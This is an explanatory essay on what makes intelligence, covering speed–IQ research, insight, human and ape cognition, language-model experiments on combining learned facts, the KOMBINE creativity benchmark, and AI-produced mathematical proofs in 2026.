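Sheppard and Vernon (2008), in *Intelligence and speed of information-processing*, reviewed 172 studies with 53,542 participants. The average correlation between speed and intelligence was −0.24, according to *Binding Costs in Processing Efficiency as Determinants of Cognitive Ability*. The correlation is negative because shorter times tend to go with higher scores. For inspection time, a 2001 meta-analysis by Grudnik and Kranzler, covering more than 4,100 people, found a correlation of −0.30, which strengthened to −0.51 after they corrected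 for flaws in the studies. One common flaw is testing students, whose scores are high and close together. This makes correlations look smaller than they are in the whole population, according to *The Psychologist*, the British Psychological Society's magazine.

Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in test scores that speed "explains", in the statistical sense that knowing people's speed reduces uncertainty about their scores by that much. The last column below may be easier to picture. It assumes that speed and test scores both follow a bell curve.

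| Measure of speed | Size of correlation | Variation explained | How often the faster of two people scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over 172 studies | 0.24 | 6% | 58% |
| Inspection time, uncorrected | 0.30 | 9% | 60% |
| Four-choice reaction time at age 50 | 0.47 | 22% | 66% |
| Inspection time, corrected | 0.51 | 26% | 67% |

A coin toss would pick the higher scorer 50% of the time. Speed is clearly related to intelligence, but even the largest of these figures leaves about three-quarters of the variation unexplained. Any single task is also an imperfect measure of speed. *Fluid Intelligence Emerges from Representing Relations* notes that one elementary task typically shares about 10% of its variation with an intelligence test, and that researchers find stronger links when they combine several tasks.

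The correlation also depends on the task. Der and Deary cite a range from −0.22 for simple reactions to −0.40 for a choice among eight buttons. This is awkward for Jensen's theory, because if intelligence were basically speed, the purest measure of speed should predict it best. The eight-choice task is a less pure measure, since people also have to remember which button goes with which signal and keep their attention on the task. Inspection time has a similar problem. After more than 25 years of research, Nettelbeck (2001) concluded in *Correlation between inspection time and psychometric abilities* that it does not measure the speed of any single mechanism.

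### Whether speed causes intelligence

The correlation might arise partly because many intelligence tests have a time limit. The test in Der and Deary's study allowed ten minutes for 65 questions, or about nine seconds each. *How Speededness of a Reasoning Test and the Complexity of Mental Speed* separated the effect of the time limit from reasoning ability and found that the correlation with reaction time weakened from −0.42 to −0.32. Time limits therefore account for some, but not most, of the link.

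Faster processing might still not cause higher intelligence. Healthier nerve fibres could make a person both quicker and better at reasoning. Sheppard and Vernon found that much of the link between speed and intelligence comes from genes that affect both, but this would be true whether speed caused intelligence or the genes influenced each separately. The direct test is to make people faster and see whether they become more intelligent.

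Schubert, Hagemann and colleagues (2018), in *Faster, but not smarter*, used nicotine patches to test whether speeding people up raises their intelligence scores. Each person took the tests once with nicotine and once with a placebo, and neither they nor the experimenters knew which was which. To measure speed, the team had participants memorise a short list and then decide whether a new item was on it. *Faster equals smarter?*, a conference abstract on the experiment, reports that nicotine shortened the reaction times of the 47 participants. It also made the P3, a peak in the brain's electrical activity that normally follows a stimulus by a few tenths of a second, occur earlier. Intelligence scores did not change significantly. The team concluded that the results contradict theories in which speed causes intelligence, and suggested that some structural property of the brain affects both.

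That conclusion is stronger than the evidence. Suppose nicotine made people faster by a third of a standard deviation (a standard measure of how much people differ), and that speed caused the whole of a correlation of 0.24. On the usual IQ scale, where a standard deviation is 15 points, scores would rise by only

0.33 × 0.24 × 15 ≈ 1.2 points

An experiment with 47 people could easily miss such a small gain. The difference in scores had a p-value of 0.078, which means chance alone would produce a difference at least as large about 8% of the time. An older experiment, *Smoking and Raven IQ*, found that people scored higher on a reasoning test in a session in which they smoked. But smokers know whether they have had a cigarette, and going without one may have lowered their scores in the other session. So far, the nicotine experiments establish little except that a modest increase in speed does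 not produce a large increase in intelligence.

Schirner, Deco and Ritter (2023) point out in *Learning how network structure shapes decision-making for bio-inspired computing* that people can get faster at speed tasks through training, but the improvement does not carry over to tasks they have not practised.

### Slower on hard problems

In Schirner and colleagues' own study of 1,176 young adults, people with higher g were faster on simple speed tests, as usual, but took longer to reach their correct answers on a test of pattern puzzles. The correlation between g and the typical time taken to reach a correct answer was 0.50. The test had 24 puzzles, arranged from easy to hard, and no time limit.

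The test ended after five wrong answers in a row, so high scorers might have looked slow only because they reached the hard puzzles. Schirner and colleagues therefore compared times on each puzzle. High scorers were faster on the first eight puzzles and slower on the remaining sixteen.

Part of this could come from guessing. The puzzles are multiple-choice, so some of the low scorers who got a hard one right were probably lucky, and a guess takes little time. The study also cannot show how fast anyone was thinking, because the time a solution takes depends on two things:

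time = number of steps / steps per second

Suppose Ben considers 20 possibilities at two per second and gives up on the rest, while Aisha considers 60 at three per second. Aisha thinks faster but takes 20 seconds to Ben's 10. So the result is evidence against the idea that intelligent people reach answers sooner, but not against the idea that they complete more steps per second. It does show that speed is not the only factor, since Aisha also has to keep going and avoid settling for the first plausible answer.

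Schirner and colleagues also simulated the brains of 650 participants, fitting each simulation to that person's brain scans. When activity in different regions was more closely synchronised, a simulated decision circuit took longer to weigh the evidence and made fewer mistakes. This is a plausible way for a brain to trade speed for accuracy. But synchrony in the simulations had a correlation of only 0.13 with participants' actual times, so it explained less than 2% of the variation in them.

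### Ten bits per second

Human behaviour looks extremely slow when engineers' units are used. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that people act at a rate of about 10 bits per second. One bit is the information in a single yes-or-no choice. Their estimate comes from existing studies and from records in competitions, and the simplest case is an expert typist who copies 120 words a minute:

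2 words per second × 5 characters per word × 1 bit per character = 10 bits per second

A character of English carries only about one bit of information because English is so predictable. Almost everyone can guess what follows "the next lett". Typists slow down sharply when they have to copy random characters.

Other activities give similar figures. A Rubik's cube has about 2^65 arrangements, so memorising one takes about 65 bits. A champion who solved a cube blindfolded had studied it for about 5.5 seconds, a rate of 11.8 bits per second. A contestant who memorised the order of a shuffled pack of cards in 12.74 seconds took in nearly 18 bits per second. The eyes and other senses take in about a billion bits per second, roughly a hundred million times as much.

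The figure of 10 bits per second is a rough average. Zheng and Meister's own table includes 39 bits per second for speech, 28 to 45 for reading and 30 to 50 for recognising objects. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) calls the estimate contested. In a *New York Times* report by Zimmer (2024), the neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei accepted the estimate for conscious tasks but thought the total would be vastly higher if it included the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk and recover from a stumble. The calculation leaves these signals out by design. As *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains, it counts only differences that change the outcome of the task, so it ignores how hard a typist strikes a key.

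These objections affect the size of the estimate more than its bearing on intelligence. Even at 50 bits per second, people would be far slower than any home internet connection, yet the connection cannot reason. Copying also scores higher on this measure than thinking does. An expert typist working at 10 bits per second could copy the roughly 150,000 words of *On the Origin of Species* in 21 hours. Darwin published the book two decades after reading Malthus, so his rate was thousands of times lower.

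Despite this low rate, the brain processes an enormous amount of information in parallel. Zheng and Meister estimate that a single neuron in the cortex transmits about as much information as the whole person's behaviour, and the brain has billions of neurons. They say it is unexplained why all that parallel work produces only one slow stream of decisions.

### Whether insight is a separate ability

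If speed explains only part of intelligence, insight might be one of the things it leaves out. In 1987, the psychologists Janet Metcalfe and David Wiebe asked people to rate every 15 seconds how close they felt to solving a problem. The ratings rose steadily on algebra problems but stayed low on insight problems until just before the answer arrived. One insight problem asked when a lake was half covered by water lilies that double in area every day and cover it completely on day 60. Working forwards from the first lily doesn't help, but working backwards from day 60 immediately gives the answer, day 59.

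In *Much Ado About Aha!* (2018), Adam Chuderski and Jan Jastrzębski concluded that insight problems, which people often solve suddenly, depend largely on the same abilities as other problems. They gave people insight problems together with tests of reasoning and working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it. Scores on these tests were strongly related to how many insight problems people solved, whereas the relationship would be weak if insight were a separate ability.

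There is some evidence on the other side. Consider this false equation in Roman numerals made of matchsticks, which the solver must correct by moving one match:

III = III + III

The answer is to lay the upright match of the plus sign flat, which gives III = III = III. Most people miss it because they assume an equation has only one equals sign. In 2005, Carlo Reverberi and colleagues gave puzzles of this kind to patients with damage to the side of the frontal lobes, an area important for working memory. Of these patients, 82% solved the hardest type, compared with 43% of healthy people. A good working memory may sometimes keep a person working on the wrong version of a problem. But this was a small study of one kind of puzzle, and patients with such damage do worse on most reasoning tasks.

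The two sets of findings are compatible, because Metcalfe and Wiebe measured how a solution feels as it arrives, while Chuderski and Jastrzębski measured who finds it. An ordinary search could feel sudden if most of it happened outside awareness, as Poincaré believed his did. Replacing a bad description of a problem also takes working memory, because the solver has to notice what the old description assumes and keep a new one in mind long enough to try it. Insight is therefore probably a distinct kind of event that doesn't depend on a separate ability.

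This conclusion is less damaging to the connection account than it sounds. *Fluid Intelligence Emerges from Representing Relations* argues that people can reason about new problems because they can represent how things are related. In a pattern puzzle, for example, the solver has to see how shapes change along each row and down each column, and how the two changes combine. If this is right, psychologists' tests of reasoning have been measuring something close to connection-making. But a test designer put those relations in the puzzle. A high score shows that a person can find a connection someone else has put there, which is easier than finding one that nobody knows exists, as Swanson did.

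### Humans and other apes

People differ much less from one another in intelligence than they do from chimpanzees, and speed explains little of that larger gap. There is no good evidence that human neurons signal faster than chimpanzee neurons. In a Kyoto University experiment published in 2007, a young chimpanzee named Ayumu saw five numerals for about a fifth of a second, then touched their positions in order more accurately than university students could. People who practised the task later caught up with him, but slow perception clearly did not hold him back.

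Derek Penn, Keith Holyoak and Daniel Povinelli (2008) argued in *Darwin's Mistake* that human minds differ from animal minds in kind. Many animals can learn that two objects are alike or that one is larger. They claimed that only humans can reason about relations between relations, as Gentner's analogy between the atom and the solar system requires.

In a common test of their claim, an animal sees two identical shapes, AA, and must choose between BB and CD. The correct choice is BB, which shares no shapes with AA but has the same relation between its parts. Some chimpanzees have passed, especially those that had learned symbols for "same" and "different". Penn and his co-authors reply that an animal could pass by noticing how mixed each display looks, without comparing relations. This is a reasonable reply to any one experiment, but it becomes less convincing as animals pass more varied tests.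 A 2015 study reported that crows had passed without training on relations.

Jessica Cantlon and Steven Piantadosi (2024) argue in *Uniquely Human Intelligence Arose from Expanded Information Capacity* that the gap between human and animal minds came from an increase in the total amount of information that human minds can process and share among memory, attention and learning. In their view, evolution did not add a special faculty for language or logic. A larger capacity could still make new kinds of thought possible, so a small increase would look like a new ability. For example, to compare "the planet revolves around the sun" with "the electron revolves around the nucleus", a mind has to keep track of four objects and two relations. A mind with room for only three items could understand either statement but could never compare them, however fast it ran.

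*The prefrontal cortex*, a review of research on monkeys and humans, contains some evidence for both views. It finds that the basic functions of the front of the brain are similar across these species, but that humans have much stronger working memory. It also finds that a region at the very front has expanded greatly in humans and appears to help people link information that is far apart in time or physically dissimilar. This ability could come from added capacity or from a new mechanism.

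A large number of neurons is not enough to produce human intelligence. An elephant has about three times as many neurons as a person, although nearly all of them are in the cerebellum, which mainly coordinates movement. Cantlon and Piantadosi's explanation requires the extra capacity to be in the right systems, and a defender of Penn's view could call that arrangement the new mechanism. The strongest argument for the capacity explanation is that it predicts human advantages in many unrelated tasks, including memory for sequences, without a separate explanation for each.

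### The part played by culture

Adult humans also learn from what earlier generations worked out, an advantage that no brain measurement captures. In 2007, Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same set of tests to 105 children aged about two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. The children did no better than the chimpanzees at tasks about space, quantities and causes, but much better at social tasks, including copying a solution they had been shown.

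This supports the data account, because culture gives each person a much broader range of material than anyone could gather alone. It also explains how human abilities can grow while human brains stay much the same. *Humans 40,000 y ago developed a system of conventional signs* analyses sequences of marks that some of the first modern humans in Central Europe made on objects. The sequences could have carried roughly as much information as the earliest protocuneiform, the accounting signs that people in Mesopotamia began to use more than 30,000 years later. This doesn't show that the marks encoded anything. But later writing systems carried clearly more information, and the people who invented them probably had no better brains than the people who made the marks.

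Writing also makes up for some of the brain's limits. Few people can multiply two six-digit numbers in their heads, because they lose track of the intermediate results. A ten-year-old can do it on paper, using a notation for numbers that took thousands of years to develop.

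## Experiments on whether language models connect what they know

Dwarkesh Patel asked why language models, which have memorised almost everything people have written, had not made a single new connection that led to a discovery (Marginal Revolution's *Dwarkesh’s Question* gives the full question). He argued that even a moderately intelligent person who had memorised that much would notice that two different things cause the same symptom and would see a cure. Swanson made such connections by hand, so if knowledge were enough, models should have made many.

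People have offered several answers. The economist Tyler Cowen, who posted the question, had joked in 2023 that models probably had made such connections and "we just haven't asked them", but he later found this less clear. Gwern suggested two causes. The first is that developers freeze a model's parameters after training, so it learns nothing from its own work. He knew of nobody who had produced anything strikingly new while unable to form new memories. The second is that models don't think between tasks, and he designed his daydreaming loop to fill this gap. Another answer is that a discovery usually takes weeks or years of collecting material and discarding ideas, and the chatbots of 2023 could not work on anything for that long.

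Models have since produced new mathematical proofs, so the question's premise is out of date, at least in mathematics. But all four answers rely on the assumption that a model could connect two facts under the right conditions. Researchers can test this by teaching a model made-up facts, so that it cannot have read the connection anywhere.

### Two facts learned separately

In an early test in 2024, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues further trained language models on the distances between named cities and one city whose name they had replaced with a number. A model could then identify the hidden city as Paris without writing out any reasoning, although no single distance was enough to reveal it. The method was unreliable, particularly with smaller models and more complicated patterns.

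In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) tested models on a task that sounds easier, but the results were worse. They invented 693 pairs of facts, such as that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. Answering a "two-hop" question, such as "In which city was Russ's spouse born?", requires both facts. For 450 pairs, the training material included both facts and the two-hop question with its answer, so that the models could learn how to combine facts. For the other 243, it included only the separate facts.

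GPT-4o and three smaller models learned the separate facts almost perfectly. They usually answered the new two-hop questions correctly if they could write out the middle step ("The person Russ is married to, Hay, was born in Showing"). When they had to answer immediately, they did no better than chance.

The failure depended heavily on how a model had learned the facts. Llama 3 8B, one of the smaller models, answered some two-hop questions immediately if both facts had appeared in the same training document or were both in the prompt. It also did better when one of the facts was real. For example, Balesni and colleagues taught it that an invented person's favourite programming language was Scala, then asked who created that person's favourite language. The model recalled the invented facts more than 99% of the time and the real ones about 65% of the time, but it answered only about 20% of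 the two-hop questions. That is roughly a third of the 64% or so it would have answered if it had always combined the facts it knew. The team could not explain why one real fact made such a difference.

Questions built from real facts can make models seem better at connecting facts than they are. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues give the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model may answer correctly without working out the year, because her name appeared so often with "United States" in its training data. They therefore excluded questions if the name in the question and the answer might have appeared together in training.

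### Why a model can miss A–C

A language model produces each token by running calculations through a series of layers, each of which works on the output of the one before. For the model to answer the question about Russ immediately, an early layer has to get from Russ to Hay, and a later layer from Hay to Showing.

One possible problem is that the model stores the two facts in the wrong order. If Hay's birthplace is in an early layer, the calculation has already passed that layer by the time the model identifies Hay. But if facts were scattered evenly over the layers, about half of all pairs would be in the right order by chance, and the models did far worse than that. Balesni and colleagues also forced the right order by training the lower layers on the first facts and the higher layers on the second ones, but the model still failed.

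They think the more likely problem is that the model represents the same name in two different ways. Training on "Russ is married to Hay" teaches the model to produce "Hay" as an output, while training on "Hay was born in Showing" teaches it to use "Hay" as an input. Nothing requires these two internal versions of Hay to match, so the model may be unable to use the result of the first step to begin the second.

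Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, found evidence for a mismatch of this kind. They trained a small eight-layer network from scratch on artificial facts, so they knew exactly what its training data contained. The data included every fact on its own and some two-hop combinations. After long training, the network could also answer new combinations, but only if the second fact had been the second step of a combination in training. The first fact did not need to have appeared in a combination. If the second fact had appeared only on its own, more training did not help.

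The network had usually worked out the middle item correctly by the fifth layer, and the problem was in the layers above. When the network recalled a single fact, the lower layers found the answer and the upper layers only had to turn it into a word, so the upper layers had never learned to look up that fact themselves.

Writing down the middle step avoids both problems. Once the model has written "Hay", that token goes back in at the first layer, in the same form as in training, and the model can use every layer again. Zhang and colleagues got a similar effect without words by passing the network's internal result through the same layers a second time. This "looped" network could answer every kind of combination that the ordinary one had failed on.

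The remedy seems fragile, however. In *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, Zhang and Chen (2026) tested an ordinary network and a looped one on an artificial set of texts. Both failed almost all questions whose middle item had appeared in no two-hop training example. Zhang and Chen then designed looped networks that pass the middle item on as a token. Two of the three versions answered these questions almost perfectly, but only when they were trained to predict just the answers. When the networks had to predict every token, as language models do, their accuracy rose and then declined, even though they could still recall both facts. This shows that a model can lose the ability to connect facts it still knows.

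### Larger models

Moderately large models can struggle to combine two facts even when both are in the prompt. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports a test of models with 8 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens. Each prompt gave three people's birth years and three statements that someone was born in the same year as someone else, then asked for a birth year that could be found only by combining a statement with one of the given years. The best models were right about half the time, compared with a third for guessing, and adding 500 tokens of background text to the prompt removed most of that advantage. Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?*, also found that distracting statements could reduce language models to guessing. A small network that they trained on such problems guessed for a long time and then suddenly reached 100%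 accuracy.

More training can therefore produce the ability. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025) reached the same conclusion, but found that models need a lot of training data.

The leading commercial models are better at this. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, gave them questions such as which element's atomic number equals Tesla's age at death. He died at 86, so the answer is radon. Hardly anyone would have written down that combination before. When the models answered immediately, Gemini 3 Pro got 60% of two-hop questions and 34% of three-hop questions right, while Claude Opus 4 got 31% and 7%.

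These figures are close to what we would expect if each connection succeeded or failed independently. A three-hop question needs two connections, and if each succeeds 60% of the time, both succeed 36% of the time. If that pattern continued, Gemini would get a chain of ten connections right less than 1% of the time. A model that writes out its steps has to make only one connection at a time, so it can follow much longer chains.

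These experiments partly answer Patel. A model that learns about fish oil from one paper and about Raynaud's disease from another does not automatically learn that fish oil might help with Raynaud's. It could probably work that out in writing, but only if something made it think about both papers at once. A two-hop question does this by naming the starting point and both relations, but Swanson had no such question. The results therefore fit two explanations, that nobody asked models for the connections and that models do no background thinking, better than the idea that models cannot connect facts at all. They also count against a simple version of the data account, since having both facts was often not enough to connect them.

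### Choosing the connection before writing it

Inventing something requires finding a connection that nobody has supplied. To write the joke "What kind of shoes do spies wear? Sneakers", the writer has to think of "sneakers" first, even though it comes last. In *Roll the dice & look before you leap*, Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues (2025) reduced this kind of task to a form in which a computer can check every answer.

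In their simplest task, each of many "parents" has a set of "children". The model sees examples made of two children followed by the parent they share, as "shoes" and "spies" share "sneakers". It must then produce new examples. Its score is

(different outputs that are correct and not in the training data) / (all outputs)

If a model produces 1,000 examples, of which 700 repeat the training data, 100 are wrong and 50 repeat another new example, its score is 150 / 1,000, or 15%.

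Next-token training handles this badly because the parent comes after both children in the text. To predict the parent, the model only has to find what the children have in common. Nagarajan and colleagues call this a Clever Hans cheat, after the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's body language. Once the model has learned the cheat, training doesn't push it to choose a parent in advance.

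The model then has to learn which child can follow which, without using the parent to connect them. Suppose there are 100 parents with 50 children each. A model that chose the parent first would need to learn 100 × 50 = 5,000 links. A model that goes directly from one child to the next has to learn 100 × 50 × 49 = 245,000 ordered pairs. It can still learn them, but it needs far more examples.

Putting the parent first would make this task easy. Another task rules out that solution by requiring three items that are all linked to one another, so no item is a natural starting point. Two more tasks require a jumbled list of links that would form a ring or a line if put in order.

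Nagarajan and colleagues compared ordinary training with methods that make a model predict several tokens at once, without seeing the earlier tokens in that group. These methods raised a 2-billion-parameter model's score nearly fivefold on the two tasks about finding connections. The main problem with ordinary training was that the models repeated examples they had learned. Putting a string of random characters at the start of each example also made the outputs more varied, even when the model always chose the most probable token. The researchers do not know why this works.

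This is good evidence that next-token training is an inefficient way to learn this kind of planning, but not that such training makes it impossible. Nagarajan and colleagues expect the gap to shrink as training data grows. They did not test reinforcement learning or written reasoning, and a model that can make notes could write down "sneakers" before it starts the joke. They doubt that notes would always be enough, because a model might have to list every candidate, and there can be too many to list. That concern is fair for tasks where the model has no sense of which candidates are promising. Their tasks reward only new combinations of a familiar type, which is a much weaker kind of novelty than Kekulé's ring.

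### KOMBINE: connections between unrelated things

The blending test that Schapiro and colleagues gave 35 language models is part of a larger benchmark called KOMBINE. They chose 283 widely known things, including gravity, jazz, Cleopatra and soap, from 21 fields and randomly paired things from different fields. Each model then had to find associations, analogies and blends.

- **Association** requires every link in the chain to be a true statement. Claude Opus 5 got from radio to the Milky Way through the song "Vincent", which radio stations played, then Vincent van Gogh, whom the song honours, and his painting *The Starry Night*.
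- **Analogy** asks for two chains with the same relations, and then for an invention that carries something from one side to the other. Given the blue whale and the mattress, Claude Fable 5 noted that a whale's skin hosts barnacles and a mattress's cover hosts dust mites. A vacuum cleaner removes dust mites, so it invented a "whale groomer drone" that removes barnacles.
- **Blending** asks for a general description that fits both things, and then for the blend itself. Claude Opus 4.5 merged Adam Smith and bacteria into a "market colony", in which local signals create order without central control and exchange protocols evolve.

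To be valid, an association must contain only true statements, an analogy must also have two chains that match, and a blend must have a general description that fits both things. An invalid answer gets zero on every measure. For valid answers, a program calculates surprise, which is how far apart in meaning the connected ideas are, and originality, which is how far the answer is from other answers to the same item. In the analogy and blending tasks, other language models also judge whether the invention makes sense and uses the connection. The score for a task is the average of its measures. In association, for example, Claude Opus 4.6 got 77.4 for validity, 52.1 for surprise and 24.6 for originality, which average 51.4.

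The table shows how often the models and the 75 people gave valid answers.

| Task | Average of 35 models | Best model | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | 59.0% | 77.6% (GPT-5.2) | 22.1% |
| Analogy | 53.4% | 86.7% (Claude Opus 4.6) | 32.9% |
| Blending | 43.4% | 83.3% (GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 12.8% |

Blending was the hardest task on average, but this may not be a lasting limit. At least one model succeeded on every pair, and GPT-5.6 Sol produced valid blends more often than valid analogies (83.3% compared with 70.0%).

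GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest overall score, 55.2 out of 100, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 54.4. People scored 13.7, below all 35 models. At analogy, people outscored only Kimi K2, and at blending, only Phi-4.

People scored below almost every language model mostly because too many of their answers were invalid, so the results don't show that people are less creative. Dividing the surprise score by the share of valid answers gives people's valid associations 63% for surprise, close to Claude Opus 4.6's 67%. The format also suits models, because participants had to write their ideas as short three-part statements, match the relations in two chains, and get every fact right. Any item they skipped counted as zero. Schapiro and colleagues add that scientists and artists might do better than the average participant.

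Knowledge probably explains part of the gap too. The models' associations more often used named people and places, such as Galileo and London, while humans more often used everyday objects and states, such as rocks and disease. Knowing thousands of songs and paintings makes it easier to find a true chain from radio to the Milky Way. In this respect, the result supports the data account.

The ranking of individual models deserves little weight because each model produced only about 30 pairs per task (2,070 inventions in total over two tasks). With 30 pairs, a validity rate near 50% has a standard error of about 9 percentage points. KOMBINE also seems to measure something different from the ability to learn new games. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 52.0 on KOMBINE and Claude Opus 5 scored 37.6, although Opus 5 did far better on ARC-AGI-3.

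The gap was much narrower in a smaller test of wordplay. In *A Comparative Approach to Assessing Linguistic Creativity*, Dinu, Florescu and Resceanu (2025) asked 24 students and 24 models to invent words and metaphors, such as "fur missiles" for small angry dogs. The models averaged 0.52 and the students 0.48. The models' small lead is doubtful because the students were writing in a second language and the scoring program relied partly on GPT-4.

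### The same inventions from different models

Different models' inventions overlapped mostly in blending. When blending opera and documentary film, Claude Fable 5.1 proposed a "testimony opera" and Gemini 3.7 Flash a "docu-opera". Both included archival footage and took their melodies from recorded speech.

About 37.3% of blends shared at least two properties with another model's invention, compared with only 2.6% of analogies. Part of the difference probably comes from the tasks, because a blend has to draw on both of the given things, while an analogy can carry over almost anything from one side. Two models from the same company were more than twice as likely to match as two from different companies (9.3% against 4.1%), perhaps because companies reuse training data and methods.

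Good ideas can occur more than once. Alfred Russel Wallace arrived at natural selection independently of Darwin, and both were thinking of Malthus. But a company that runs a million copies of one model to search for new connections will pay to generate many of the same connections repeatedly.

### What random pairs say about discovery

In KOMBINE, the model receives a pair of things and has to find a connection between them. A large part of Swanson's achievement was choosing fish oil and Raynaud's disease out of all the topics in medicine. A model could score very well on KOMBINE and still be unable to identify which pairs are worth considering.

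The benchmark also doesn't measure whether a connection is worth making. The whale groomer drone can count as a success even if nobody checks whether whales would be better off without barnacles. Schapiro and colleagues mention that older creativity tests, such as naming words that are as unrelated as possible, are often poor predictors of the quality of a model's scientific ideas. The same could be true of KOMBINE, since they don't compare its scores with real discoveries.

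KOMBINE does show that current models can often produce a valid link between distant ideas when asked. This is evidence against the view that models can only repeat connections they have read. The generating half of Gwern's loop requires this ability.

### Ideas that looked better before anyone tried them

Research proposals are a more realistic test because someone can carry them out. In 2024, Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto asked specialists in language processing to write research ideas and had a language model generate ideas on the same topics. Other specialists, who did not know which ideas were the model's, rated the model's ideas as more novel than the human ones. Schapiro and colleagues write that such ideas tend to be more novel but less practical.

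The high ratings for novelty may be partly mistaken. Nagarajan and colleagues cite later work that found models' research ideas are often existing ideas reworded. A reviewer who has not read the original paper would not recognize the idea as an old one.

In a follow-up study published in 2025, Si and his co-authors randomly assigned each of 43 researchers one idea, from either an expert or the model. Each researcher spent more than 100 hours carrying it out. Other experts reviewed the resulting papers, again without knowing where the ideas came from. Scores for the model's ideas fell much more than scores for the human ones, which erased the model's lead, and the human ideas scored higher on several measures.

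This is stronger evidence than any rating of an idea on paper, because the researchers were randomly assigned ideas and had to make them work. It suggests that the specialists who wrote ideas had a better sense of what would work, and that reviewers could not see this from a proposal. The study was small, and a project of about 100 hours may be too short for an ambitious idea to succeed. Current models might also do better than the 2024 model that was tested, but in 2026 Schapiro and colleagues still listed this gap among the main weaknesses of language models.

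## The mathematical results of 2026: new ideas or a great deal of work

Each of Si's researchers spent more than 100 hours testing one research idea in language processing. By contrast, a computer can check a mathematical proof in hours if every step is in a formal language, and it rejects any step that does not follow. This makes mathematics the easiest field for telling a model's real discoveries from plausible nonsense. In 2026, models solved open problems in mathematics far faster than forecasters expected.

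Two remarks from early in the year give a standard for judging these results. In February, Martin Hairer, a winner of the Fields Medal, said he had not seen a genuinely new idea from a language model. The second remark was about the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about prime numbers. In March, Terence Tao of UCLA told Dwarkesh Patel that he expected a proof to need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between two unconnected areas, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. By late November, a mathematician working with a model had proved the hypothesis.

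A sceptic can still explain such a success without crediting the model with any insight. The model might have kept trying known techniques, under a good mathematician's direction, until a checker accepted the result.

### The unit distance problem

On 20 May, OpenAI announced that one of its models had settled Paul Erdős's 1946 question of how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart.

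A large square grid of *n* points has many pairs exactly one unit apart if the unit is chosen carefully. If the unit is the spacing of the grid, each point away from the edge has four neighbours at that distance, which makes about 2*n* pairs. If the unit is five spacings, each such point has 12 neighbours, because 25 is both 5² + 0² and 3² + 4², and there are about 6*n* pairs. With a unit of √1105 spacings, there are 32 neighbours and about 16*n* pairs.

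The best grids therefore have slightly more pairs than any fixed multiple of *n*. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better, meaning that for any fixed ε above 0, the number of pairs stays below *n*^(1+ε) once *n* is large enough. The model refuted this with arrangements that have more than *n*^(1+δ) pairs for some fixed δ above 0.

Grid points correspond to the Gaussian integers, numbers of the form *a* + *bi*, and arithmetic in that number system determines how many steps have the same length. The model replaced the Gaussian integers with much larger number systems. To show that suitable ones exist, it used infinite class field towers, which Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich had discovered in 1964 while working on a problem in pure number theory. Outside mathematicians checked and explained the argument, and Will Sawin then reworked it to obtain an explicit value for δ.

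This is close to what Swanson did with fish oil. The technique had been in print for six decades, but people who study arrangements of points seldom use it. The result supports the connection account, because the model applied the technique to a problem where nobody had seen that it would be useful. It also supports the data account, since few people know both subjects well. It is weaker evidence of a new idea in Hairer's sense, because both parts were old.

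### Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. One of the seven Millennium Prize Problems is to determine whether a flow that starts smoothly must stay smooth or can break down in a finite time. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for solving each problem. Under the official wording, proving that a flow can break down when a smooth outside force pushes the fluid also counts as a solution. On 8 September, OpenAI announced that its AI agents had solved this forced version, and published the full argument in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check proofs.

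People had been close. Hours earlier, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had described the progress he had made with Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic who was working on the problem in a personal capacity. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) traces their approach to a programme that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa started. On 20 November, Buckmaster and Alpöge announced a stronger result than OpenAI's.

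Mathematicians complained that they had learned little from OpenAI's proof. Buckmaster called the episode a "Deep Blue–Kasparov moment", and De Toffoli and Duede (2026) ask in *After Math* whether mathematics is about to be "solved" in the sense that people apply to chess. The comparison suggests that the result came from brute force, because Deep Blue won by examining an enormous number of positions. The mathematicians' complaint does not settle whether it did, because a proof can contain a new idea that nobody has yet extracted.

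At least one reader did learn something from OpenAI's earlier work. Alpöge writes that he explored the company's proof of the Ehrhart conjecture and saw that the proof handled solutions of a difficult equation accurately. He concluded at once that the Navier–Stokes problem would be solved.

### The October release

On 6 October, OpenAI released hundreds of results at once. The Next Web reported 722 manuscripts, while Understanding AI counted 706 significant results. Many came with Lean proofs, and OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors. Few mathematicians write that many papers in a lifetime, so the release is strong evidence that AI can do a great deal of work. But a list of successes doesn't show what share of attempts succeeded, and the number of manuscripts doesn't show how many contain a new idea.

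The most celebrated result was a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. Riemann's zeta function takes a complex number, which has a real and an imaginary part. Riemann's hypothesis is that, apart from the negative even numbers, the function is zero only where the real part is 1/2. The positions of these zeros determine how evenly the primes are spread. For example, there are 37,607,912,018 primes below 10^12, and the standard estimate is too high by only 38,263.

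If no zero has a real part above θ (theta), the error in the estimate for the number of primes below *x* is at most about *x*^θ. The number of primes below 10^100, for example, has 98 digits. Under the Riemann Hypothesis, θ is 1/2 and roughly the first half of the estimate's digits are correct. The quasi-Riemann hypothesis states only that some θ below 1 works. Mathematicians had not been able to prove even this, although a θ of 0.9 would guarantee only the first few digits.

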